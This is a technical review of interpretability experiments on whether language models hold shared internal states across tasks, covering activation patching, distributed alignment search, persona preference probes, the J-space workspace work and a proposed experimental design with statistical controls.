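| Model and prompts | Layer | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in source answer (nats) | Result |
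|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, comparisons | 8 | 0.95 | −0.210 | wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons | 6 | 1.04 | −0.015 | almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | 25 | 1.02 | +0.001 | almost no effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8 | 0.95 | +0.126 | controls moved about as much |

Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that gave good repair when restored at the prompt, but none of them passed the transfer test. Some other heads had failed at the third rung because the model needed them only while it produced the answer. For example, restoring the leading arithmetic head in Qwen repaired all the damage when done at the answer but only 2 per cent when done at the prompt.

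Moving a subspace of another Qwen head came closest to succeeding. The subspace carries information about order across numbers, letters, dates and times. Adding it in a later layer shifted the output toward the source's answer by 0.222 nats, and adding it more strongly had a larger effect. But this changed no answers, even where the model's top answers were nearly tied, and the same-answer controls produced shifts of similar size.

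### None of 32 answers

Quirke also tested directions in the residual stream, in case a portable operation appears only when the model has to combine operations. Qwen received problems of the form (a ± b) × c. In an invented example, (5 + 3) × 2 is 16 and (5 − 3) × 2 is 4. Quirke averaged the difference between the model's states for plus and minus and added this direction while the model wrote its answer. A classifier could easily read the operation from the same layer. If the direction controlled the operation, adding it should have turned 4 into 16 or the reverse.

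It did so in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. When n trials produce no success, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson 95 per cent interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

which is 0.109 for n = 32. A true success rate of one in ten would therefore be compatible with the result, but not the rate of 0.30 that Quirke had set as a reference in advance. Problems of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result.

This is good evidence that that direction does not have a large effect in that layer. The evidence is weaker for one of the two switches in the multiplication problems, because the edit hardly changed the model's output there. Quirke tried the same experiment in Llama, but it failed its validity checks before the edit, so the result covers only Qwen.

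### Why the failures do not prove absence

A failed transfer may mean that the model has no portable state for the operation, or that the experiment could not have detected one. Quirke ran positive controls to find out which, but they were incomplete.

Quirke added a function vector to Qwen prompts that did not specify the task. Success on a comparison task rose from 0.267 to 0.800, so the method can supply a missing task. But when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, the same vector had no effect (0.00 before and after). In all the failed head transfers, the target prompt likewise already specified another computation.

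The other control tested whether the method can override an explicit request. Quirke trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to add and subtract modulo 10, from three random seeds. All three models learned the task perfectly, but only one formed a strong, compact state for the operation at the token that names it. In that model, adding the direction raised the share of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the most effective random change of the same size. The other two models had no such state to move, so their results are inconclusive. The successful result also comes from the residual stream of a toy model, not an attention head in a large one.

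Quirke ran the full transfer test with controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family, using 25 items per family and fixed templates. Many of the results for attention heads have no confidence intervals. The main tests cover only these heads, so a portable state could exist in neurons, in other directions of the residual stream or in several components together. Quirke therefore claims only that the four kinds of evidence diverge in these tests, and leaves open whether the models have a portable state for selecting a computation.

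The tests may have targeted the wrong part of the model. Request-patching overrides an explicit request in real models, but it replaces the whole residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. A single head may contribute only a small part of that state. Todd and colleagues also had some success overriding a competing request. With the antonym vector, GPT-J gave the opposite of a word in 52.7 per cent of continuations of a sentence that asked for a synonym. These results come from retrieval and vocabulary tasks, so they don't show that the same is possible for arithmetic or clock times.

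A method can also fail on a model that has a transferable task state. Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 at all, although task vectors had transferred many of the same tasks in the same models. They suspect that the function vectors were too weak compared with the residual stream, which grows in size through Gemma 3's layers.

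## Interventions fitted on one task and tested on others

Quirke moved a head's whole output from one prompt to another. A more selective approach uses an optimiser to find the part of a state that controls answers to one kind of question, freezes the result, and applies it to kinds of question not used in the search. The results of these tests fill the off-diagonal cells of the transfer matrix.

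One common method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which in its simplest form learns a single direction a. Let b be the model's state at some token of one sentence, and s its state at the matching token of a second sentence that needs a different continuation. The edit is

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

This sets b's value along a to that of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. An optimiser adjusts a, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the model continues the first sentence as it should continue the second.

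An optimiser that can adjust thousands of numbers may find a direction that only promotes the right words for the task it was fitted on. Such a direction should have little effect on a task with different answers. If it works on that task too, the two tasks share at least a coding format. But if the edit was made after the question, the result doesn't establish that they share a state.

### Sentences with a missing object

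In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so no object follows the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. A model that tracks the filler should predict a full stop after "liked". After "I know that the man liked", it should predict an object such as "him".

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether models handle seven such constructions in the same way. Four of them are:

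| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) |

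They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained a separate direction for every layer and every position from the filler onwards. They trained some directions on one construction and others on all but one. They then measured how much each edit raised the odds of the continuation that fits the other sentence, took the best layer at each position, and divided that result by the score on the constructions used in training. A ratio of 1 means an edit works as well on a new construction as on those used in training.

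In single-clause sentences, edits had a significantly larger effect on held-out constructions than on either of two control tasks, at every position. One control was subject-verb agreement ("the boy is", "the boys are"), which also links distant words but has no gap. The other used verbs with and without objects. The model again had to choose between a full stop and "him", but for a reason unrelated to fillers.

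The second control can detect a direction that simply makes a full stop more likely, but only at the verb. Before the verb, its paired sentences differ only in words that don't affect the continuation, so no edit there could transfer the right answer. The variety of constructions is a better safeguard, because the right continuation after a relative clause is "was", not a full stop.

The sharing also had limits. Embedded questions and relative clauses showed noticeably less transfer than the other constructions. Edits worked better when both sentences had the same type of filler (a person or a thing), which suggests that the direction encodes something about the particular filler as well as its presence. Edits also did not seem to transfer between one-clause and two-clause sentences. A general marker for "a gap is still to come" should still work when a clause is added, so the models may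 have learned the marker separately for each distance.

Boguraev and colleagues also found that some constructions are mainly sources of transferable edits, while others are mainly targets. Edits fitted on other constructions transferred particularly well to pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was"). The pseudo-cleft column of a transfer matrix would therefore have high values, but this may only mean that the model's prediction on pseudo-clefts is easy to disturb.

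The study is good evidence against the strong null, at least for grammar. It can't refute the weak null, because the learned direction carries about one bit of information, which the model may compute afresh in each sentence.

### Paintings, beliefs and memories

Researchers have also used DAS on richer content. A flower that is red in reality may be purple in a portrait, a belief, a memory or a hypothetical. In linguistics, Gilles Fauconnier's theory treats all of these as *mental spaces* that speakers build in the same way, while formal semantics treats them separately because they follow different logics.

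In three model families, a subspace fitted to control one type of space (counterfactual, belief, fictional or temporal) also controlled the others, well above the level of random subspaces. In the proposed mechanism, a slot holds the attributed value, such as purple, and a *router* selects which space the model reads. A shared router, like a function vector, is compatible with the model reconstructing each answer afresh. The comparison with random subspaces is also weak, because it doesn't rule out an edit that disturbs every answer of a similar form. The sharing failed in one case, where a subspace fitted to a conclusion that the model derived from a rule changed what the model inferred without a matching change in what it reported.

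### A direction for what the model prefers

The next study varies the character the model plays rather than the question. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, including mathematical problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests, and let it choose which to complete. From many such choices they computed a utility for each task, which is higher the more the model favours that task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the model's state at the end of a prompt containing only that task. The predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for new tasks and 0.83 for tasks on topics left out of training.

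To check that the probe did not merely recognise the kinds of task the model tends to like, Gilg and colleagues kept the probe fixed and changed the model's preferences. When they added "you adore cheese" or the opposite to the prompt, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese moved with the model's choices (a correlation of 0.95 over all such targeted tasks). An evil persona is a harder test because its preferences correlate slightly negatively (−0.15) with the default assistant's. A probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should therefore do worse than chance at predicting them, but this probe's predictions correlated with the persona's preferences at +0.24.

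That prediction is still weak, explaining about 6 per cent of the variance. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven personas and tested it on the other six, the probe did better in every pair than the similarity of the two personas' preferences would suggest.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, found that the assistant's probe failed on a sadistic persona, with a correlation of −0.16 with the persona's preferences. A probe trained on a villain persona reached 0.68, so the information was present but in a different direction from the one the assistant's probe used.

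The earlier report also found only weak causal effects. Adding the direction at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at those of the other shifted the model's choice by about 17 percentage points, and only on pairs where the model had no firm preference. In later experiments, Gilg and colleagues found a much larger effect when they made the same kind of edit in layer 23, which they had chosen after a search. Reversing the edit's sign moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference, because the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26, while the earlier direction came from layer 31.

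The assistant's direction also worked for six other personas, raising the average probability from about 0.05 to 0.95. In free text, the same edit made the evil persona more evil but did not make the assistant more evil. The direction therefore seems to represent something like "what the current character favours", with the persona determining what that is.

These results fit a shared coding format for preferences, and possibly more. The probe's training prompts contain one task and no request to choose, so the model evaluates tasks, in some sense, even when it doesn't have to compare them. But in the earlier report, the model also rated single tasks in words. Steering at the task's tokens influenced choices but had no noticeable effect on these ratings, while steering at the token just before the reply changed the ratings in two of three formats. If choosing and rating used the same stored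 evaluation, steering at the task's tokens should have affected both. However, steering was weak everywhere in that report, so the test is worth repeating in layer 23.

The result also doesn't hold for every model. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering did not shift them by a comparable amount. Probes also failed to transfer in either direction between Qwen's assistant and a version that further training had made sadistic. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may represent all its personas in one subspace while a larger one represents them separately, though Qwen also differs from Gemma in architecture.

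### Adding a persona to a task

If personas and tasks have separate representations, a model might combine them by simple addition. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested this with prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". For each combination of a persona X and a task Y, Xu recorded the model's state at the same point in four prompts: one with both, one with only the persona, one with only the task, and one with a neutral persona and task. The effects of persona and task are then

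Δ_X = h(persona only) − h(neutral)

Δ_Y = h(task only) − h(neutral)

and the additive prediction for the full prompt is h(neutral) + Δ_X + Δ_Y. Xu replaced the real state with this prediction and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next ten tokens changed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

In Gemma-2-2B, the median divergence at the last prompt token was 0.0004 in layer 6 and 0.033 in layer 10, but rose to 0.371 in layer 14 and 1.371 in layer 18. Addition also worked at the first two tokens of the answer, where it stayed accurate into later layers. The pattern was similar in two small Qwen models and in a larger set of 48 combinations with longer persona descriptions.

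A small divergence doesn't prove that the sum carries the persona, because the description is still in the prompt and later layers can attend to it. A further test by Xu shows that this matters. For 24 combinations, Xu checked whether the answer contained expressions typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer:

| Condition | Answers with a typical expression |
|---|---|
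| Full prompt | 16 of 24 |
| Additive prediction at the last token | 14 of 24 |
| Persona's effect subtracted at the last token | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona had no more effect than adding it, so the persona's contribution at this token hardly affects the rest of the answer.

Xu also tried to replace the description with the vector. The host prompt gave the task to "a thoughtful person", and the median divergence between its answers and those with the full persona was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction reduced this to 2.84. Even inserting the real state from the full prompt only reduced it to 2.64, so the failure isn't due to the approximation. Inserting the prediction in up to nine layers at once didn't help either.

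Xu concludes that the model keeps using the description while it writes. This is evidence against the idea that a single vector at the end of the prompt holds the persona for the whole response. But the stored keys and values of the description could still hold a persona state that every later token uses, and Xu's edits don't change them.

### Directions fitted on no particular task

The most direct claim that language models have a broadly shared state comes from Anthropic. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models contain something similar in function to the workspace described by global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain has many specialised processes that mostly work in isolation, and a small shared workspace whose contents are available to all of them.

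They looked for it among the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they computed how a small change in the residual stream at one token changes the final layer's vectors at that token and all later ones. They averaged this over positions and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "France" makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to say "France" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the *Jacobian lens*. A state's *J-space* component is the part that a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, can reproduce. It accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, and it behaves like a workspace only in layers about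 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network.

No set of questions went into the fitting, so nearly every test is off the diagonal. To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues put their directions side by side in a matrix V, read the state's coordinates c along them, and swapped the two coordinates, leaving everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged:

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and did some analyses on Opus 4.6.

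### One swap and many questions

Gurnee and colleagues directly tested whether many operations use the same representation. In prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", they replaced France with China in the J-space at every token, through a band of middle layers. The model answered with China's capital and language. Across 16 such functions, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

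But the word "France" is in the prompt, so swapping the concept at every token comes close to editing the text.

Swapping concepts that the text never names avoids this problem. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes its answer to 6. On 50 such two-step prompts, swaps produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

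Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer. This is evidence that the swap was not simply moving the answer itself, which could happen if the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8". Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging states over prompts that asked different questions about the same concept, and split each vector into its J-space component and the rest. Swapping the J-space component redirected 61 per cent of answers, although it made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance. Swapping the rest redirected 28 per cent, and only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the concept's J-space coordinates fixed.

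The experiment closest to the coin story asks several questions about one passage. The passage is in Spanish but doesn't say so, and the edit swaps "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
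| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar for eight passages. A single edit to content the text never states changes the first four answers in the way the edited content implies. The shared account predicts this, but so does the weak null with a shared coding format, because the edit is made at the question, after the passage.

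### What bypasses the workspace

For the tasks in the last two rows of the table, "Spanish" was about as readable in the J-space as it was for the others, yet changing it made no difference. The model must have used another representation of the same fact for these tasks. Changing "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space would therefore make the model name French as the passage's language but continue the passage in Spanish.

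In other cases the content isn't in the J-space until a task requires it. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there had no effect. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65. A similar test put the question before the passage. While Sonnet 4.5 processed a text about past events, "past" appeared in the J-space if the model had been asked when the events happened. It didn't appear if the model only had to predict the next word, although the model still predicted a verb in the right tense.

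This dependence on the question favours reconstruction. The model represents the length of the line or the tense of the text whatever the question, but converts that information into the widely used format only when the question calls for it. The name of a passage's language, however, appears under every task.

Gurnee and colleagues also erased the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. When the edit covered the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The edit barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests, judgements of sentiment and grammar, or extracting answers from a text. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies and open trivia questions fell well below that of the unedited Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, performance held up much better when the model wrote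 out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

### Objections and replications

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that need the J-space "flexible" and those that don't "automatic". They admit that they can't predict which group a new task will belong to, and even suggest provisionally defining "automatic" as independent of the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass it true by definition. Their own results also make the distinction less clear. They list one-step factual recall as automatic, yet a swap in the J-space changes the model's answer about the capital of France. Both findings can hold if the model normally has a second way to reach the answer, but then a successful swap shows that the model can use the J-space for a task without showing that it needs to.

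In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the name "workspace". He argues that the definition drops most of what the theory requires of a workspace, apart from properties that come with being reportable. He also points out that the logit lens, an older and simpler tool, finds much of the same structure, and that Gurnee and colleagues drew the boundary between the workspace layers and the output layers after seeing the data. Gurnee and colleagues concede these last two points, which matter more for the comparison with the brain than for whether several tasks use the same directions.

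Anthropic published invited commentaries (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), including one by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda concludes that the J-space is clearly a significant finding, whether or not it resembles a global workspace, but warns against reading too much into analyses made after the fact. On some prompts in his replication, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so a simpler explanation is possible in those cases. For example, the model could combine a general direction for "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying the country. *JLence* is an informal reimplementation for four smaller Qwen and Gemma models. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how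 the workspace depends on a model's size.

The lens's most serious limitation for finding a record of a situation is that it shows only which concepts are present, not how they are related. In the coin story, it might show "coin", "key", "tin" and "drawer" whether the coin is in the tin and the key in the drawer or the other way round. The J-space may also have too little capacity. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a long list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words so far at any comma, and earlier ones dropped out as the list went on. The model could still use attention to retrieve them from the stored context, so the J-space may hold what the model is currently working with, while the arrangement of the objects, if the model has one, is stored elsewhere.

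## Designing a test that can separate the hypotheses

None of the experiments so far has everything that a decisive test would need. Some edited the model's states only after the passage, and others used stories in which no fact changes or questions of only one form. A better test would have seven steps:

1. Name the content of the supposed state, and work out what each answer should be if that content changed.
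2. Choose questions that need this content but differ in wording, answer format and answer tokens.
3. Ask each question in a separate run that branches from the same stored context, so that no written answer can influence the next one.
4. Fit the intervention on some of the questions, then freeze it.
5. Apply it to the other questions, using new stories.
6. Run matched controls and positive controls alongside.
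7. Before looking at any test result, write down which results would lead to which verdict.

### Four stories with the same last sentence

The coin story needs a change before it can serve here. Its last sentence names both the coin and the tin, so an edit at those words might simply rewrite the sentence. This version avoids the problem: *The coin and the ring are in the drawer. The key is in the tin. The button is in the jar. Anna checks the contents of the drawer and the tin. Ben swaps the contents of the drawer and the tin.*

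The content to test is the final arrangement, meaning which container holds which objects after Ben's swap. Varying two details in the text gives four stories. The coin and the ring start together in either the drawer or the tin, with the key in the other, and Anna either checks the contents or swaps them.

| Story | Coin and ring start in | Anna | Coin and ring end in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | drawer | checks | tin |
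| B | drawer | swaps | drawer |
| C | tin | checks | drawer |
| D | tin | swaps | tin |

The last sentence is identical in all four and names no object, so any difference between the model's states at that sentence must come from the earlier text.

Because of the causal mask, the model can't compute the final arrangement before it reaches the last word of Ben's sentence. The search for a shared record of that arrangement can therefore be limited to the tokens from that word up to the point where the questions diverge. If every question begins with the same marker, such as "Question:", this span is only a few tokens long.

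The experimenter asks about story A, but copies the states of this span from one of the other stories. What happens to the answers depends on what the span contains and the model uses:

| Content of the span | Copied from B | Copied from C | Copied from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final arrangement | answers change | answers change | no change |
| Only the number of swaps | answers change | no change | answers change |
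| Only the original places | no change | answers change | answers change |
| Nothing the model uses | no change | no change | no change |

For example, if the span holds only a copy of the original places, the span from C represents the coin as starting in the tin, and the model then applies Ben's swap and answers "drawer". An experimenter who used only story C would mistake this for a stored result. The test still cannot distinguish a span that holds the final arrangement from one that holds both the original places and the number of swaps.

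### Questions and controls

Suppose the experimenter copies the span from B. A model that answers from a stored arrangement should then respond as follows:

| Question | Normal answer | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the coin? | tin | drawer |
| How many things are in the tin? | two | one |
| Name one thing in the drawer. | key | coin or ring |
| Which holds the most: (A) jar, (B) drawer, (C) tin? | C | B |
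| Where is the button? | jar | jar |
| Are the coin and the ring together? | yes | yes |

The first four questions share no answer tokens, so an edit that only makes the word "drawer" more likely can succeed only on the first. The last two answers should stay the same.

The model should answer immediately, since written reasoning would put the arrangement into the text. The experimenter should also keep only stories where the model answers every question correctly in all four versions. If the model can't count the objects in story B, its failure to give B's count after the edit isn't evidence about its internal states. Selecting stories this way limits the result to stories that are easy for the model.

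In the first test, which needs no fitting, the experimenter copies the complete states of the span in every layer. If the answers change, the span may still contain several results that the model computed separately. To check this, the experimenter fits a subspace on the *where* question alone, freezes it along with its layer and strength, and applies it to the other questions. Repeating this with each question fills the transfer matrix. Fitting the same kind of edit at the question's tokens shows whether the questions share machinery or a coding format.

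Story D is a matched control because its span comes from a different history but has the same final arrangement as A. The other two controls are a random edit of the same size and the same-answer control that Quirke used for attention heads.

An easy positive control is to add to every story a sentence that states the arrangement ("So the tin now holds the coin and the ring, and the drawer holds the key") and edit the model's internal states at that sentence. If this edit can't override the earlier sentences, failing to find a record elsewhere is only weak evidence that none exists. But the model may treat a written statement differently from something it has inferred.

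*Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026) describes a system that could serve as a control that doesn't rely on words. Four copies of a small Qwen model work in a relay. Each receives part of a problem and passes on a packet of two vectors, the only channel between them. In six trained systems where each copy could attend only to its own part, packets carrying the same value were interchangeable: swapping one for another preserved the behaviour at rates of 0.94 to 1.00. Swapping in a packet with a different value redirected the output towards the predicted answer. A comparison system also needed its packets, but they were not interchangeable even when they carried the same value. An experimenter could use the two kinds of system to check that a test can distinguish a portable state from one that is merely necessary. For the question in this report, the last copy in the relay would have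 to answer several kinds of question from the same packet.

### Invented results and a decision table

Suppose the experimenter uses 120 new stories for each question. By a rule set in advance, an edit *works* on a question if the lower limit of the 95 per cent interval for its success rate is above 0.50 and the random edit succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time. It *fails* if the upper limit is below 0.05. Anything in between counts as neither. The table gives invented numbers of successes out of 120:

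| Question | Complete span from B | Fitted edit before the question | Fitted edit after the question | Random edit after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the coin? (used for fitting) | 0 | 1 | 109 | 0 |
| How many things are in the tin? | 1 | 0 | 84 | 4 |
| Name one thing in the drawer. | 0 | 0 | 91 | 1 |
| Which holds the most? | 0 | 0 | 78 | 6 |

Copying the span from C also has no effect. The positive control succeeds, since editing the added sentence changes at least 101 of 120 answers to every question. The answers about the button and about whether the coin and the ring are together stay the same throughout.

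Before the question, both edits fail everywhere. Even one success in 120 has an upper limit of 0.046. After the question, the edit fitted on *where* works on the other three questions, with a sharing index of about 0.77. The model in this example apparently applies the swap afresh for each question, using a common mechanism. The decision table gives the verdict "shared machinery only":

| Verdict | Edits before the question | Fitted edit after the question |
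|---|---|---|
| Shared state | The fitted edit works on its own question and on all the others, and the span from D changes nothing | Any result |
| Shared machinery only | All fail on every question | Works on its own question and at least one other |
| Query-local | All fail on every question | Works on its own question and fails on the others |
| Undecided | Any other pattern, or a failed positive control | Any other pattern |

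"Shared machinery only" corresponds to the weak null and "query-local" to the strong null, so both are forms of reconstruction. If an edit made before the question works only for the *where* question, the verdict is "undecided", because a model that prepares a separate state for each question in advance fits neither hypothesis.

### What zero successes can rule out

An edit that never succeeds may still have a small effect that the experiment was too short to reveal. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of the 95 per cent interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.025:

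(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The figure is 0.025 instead of 0.05 because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end.

| Trials without a success | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.285 |
| 32 | 0.109 |
| 72 | 0.0499 |
| 120 | 0.030 |
| 368 | 0.010 |

Quirke's 32 trials thus leave a limit of about 0.11. How many trials an experimenter needs depends on the smallest effect that would matter. Eleven would have been enough to exclude Quirke's reference rate of 0.30, but bringing the limit below 0.05 takes at least 72.

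The formula is too optimistic if the trials are not independent. Seventy-two stories that differ only in their nouns may be closer to a handful of independent trials. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, handle a simple case by treating each pair of prompts and the same pair with source and target exchanged as one unit when they compute intervals.

A zero is also uninformative if the edit had no effect on the model's output. For the tests of composed arithmetic, Quirke therefore set four conditions that a run had to meet before a zero could count. The model had to answer enough of the unedited problems correctly, and replacing the prompt itself had to change the answer as expected. At least one strength of the edit had to leave the answer unchanged when the operation stayed the same, and that same strength had to disturb the output measurably. A run that failed any condition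 counted neither for nor against a portable state.

### A mediator test with preset gates

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, applies preset conditions to a related dispute. When a model solves a problem in several steps, the result might depend mainly on internal states, on the visible reasoning text, or simply on the amount of computation. A candidate internal state first has to look the same across search methods and random seeds, among other things. It then faces five tests:

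| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Temporal precedence | The state is predictive before the decisive step appears in the text |
| Necessity | Removing the state does more harm than matched sham edits |
| Sufficiency | Patching the correct state into a failing run helps more than a random patch |
| Specificity | The effect exceeds that of the strongest sham by a clear margin |
| Rescue and corruption | Keeping the state and corrupting the text does less harm than keeping the text and removing the state |

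On school mathematics problems, removing the state lowered scores by 8.6 points more than the matched sham did, and patching it in raised them by 6.3 points more. Keeping the state gave scores 4.9 points higher than keeping the text. On questions where the model had to follow a visible plan for retrieving information, keeping the state gave scores 1.9 points lower than keeping the text. Wang had predicted this reversal because the text in such tasks is part of the computation by design.

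Two features of the procedure are worth copying. Wang chose the methods on validation data and ran the final test once, and specified in advance which pattern would favour each of the three explanations. But the pass conditions contain no numbers, so "a clear margin" is open to interpretation, and the results have no confidence intervals. In the main results, a candidate qualified in all four settings, so it is unclear how easily one could fail. More importantly, none of the five tests applies the state to a different kind of question, so a state could pass them all and still serve only one task. A test for a shared mediator must therefore also require transfer to held-out questions.

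### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can change the answer as intended even though the model doesn't normally use the edited state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with a learned direction. Take a state of two numbers. The first differs by 1 between two prompts, but later layers ignore it (a *disconnected* direction). The second would change the output, but it is the same in both prompts (a *dormant* direction). Copying both numbers from one prompt to the other leaves the output unchanged. Now copy only the component along the diagonal between the two directions:

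Δ = (1, 0), d = (1, 1)/√2, edit = d(d · Δ) = (½, ½)

The edit uses the difference in the first number to shift the second by a half, which changes the output. An optimiser that searches for effective directions will readily find this direction, even though the model never used the site to transmit the content.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a well-studied task. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should prefer "Mary". Replacing the activation along a direction learned in one feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while replacing the layer's complete activation increased it by 8 per cent. Other researchers have replied that such effects may reveal real causal structure that lies unused, but unused structure does not mediate the model's answers.

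Testing on held-out questions gives only partial protection. If the dormant direction feeds into a format used to answer several questions, activating it could produce the correct change in all their answers. The experimenter therefore has to compare every learned edit with copying the complete state at the same place.

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that, as a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect. The usual objective for distributed alignment search rewards such parts. In the last state before Qwen2.5-0.5B's output, a learned direction changed the model's judgement of film reviews 2.98 times as much as the complete state did. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, the ratio was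 8.5, and 89 per cent of the learned direction's effect disappeared when they froze the attention weights. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the complete state's effect instead of maximising its own.

They recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects. If copying the complete state at a site does nothing, they advise against treating a learned effect there as evidence that the model uses that site. This is a good reason to copy the complete span first in the test with the four stories. But the check measures only the size of an effect, so it can miss an illusory direction. In a toy network that Makelov and colleagues built, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the complete state. Copying the complete state also can't serve as a baseline for the answers that should stay the same, because it changes everything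 else in the state too.

Edits can also produce states that never occur naturally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural states with those produced by three common methods, including distributed alignment search. The edited states differed from natural ones more than two sets of natural states differed from each other. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect behaviour, but others can activate pathways that are normally inactive.

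How an experimenter corrupts a prompt matters for the same reason. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding random noise to a landmark's name with substituting another landmark's name. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the feed-forward layers had a peak effect two to five times as high with noise as with substitution. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and recommend natural substitutions.

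The four stories use only natural text, but copying a span places it after sentences from a different story, which creates an unnatural mixture. Copying the span from D creates a similar mixture without changing the arrangement, so it shows how much the mixture alone disturbs the answers. A distance check can't replace this control. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a learned edit can activate a pathway that the complete state does not, even though the edit is never longer than the natural difference between the two states.

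The simplest false positive comes from an edit that transfers answer tokens or general context from the source prompt. The experimenter can detect transferred tokens by varying the answer format, and transferred context by checking whether wrong answers gained as much as the right one, as they did in Quirke's clock-time case.

### Failures that can hide a record

An edit may also fail because the model has a second route to the answer. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this affects the usual measure of a component's importance. Let Y(x, z) be the model's score for "tin" when the story is x and the component has the value z. An experimenter can put the value from another story into the original, or the original value into the other story:

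first effect = Y(x, z) − Y(x, z′)

second effect = Y(x′, z) − Y(x′, z′)

Researchers often treat the two as interchangeable. Their difference is the *interaction* between the component and the rest of the model. Suppose a record and the text are two routes to "tin", and x′ is a story that never says where the coin is. In two extreme, invented cases, the scores would be:

| | Either route is enough | The model needs both routes |
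|---|---|---|
| Y(x, z) | 1 | 1 |
| Y(x, z′) | 1 | 0 |
| Y(x′, z) | 1 | 0 |
| Y(x′, z′) | 0 | 0 |
| First effect | 0 | 1 |
| Second effect | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

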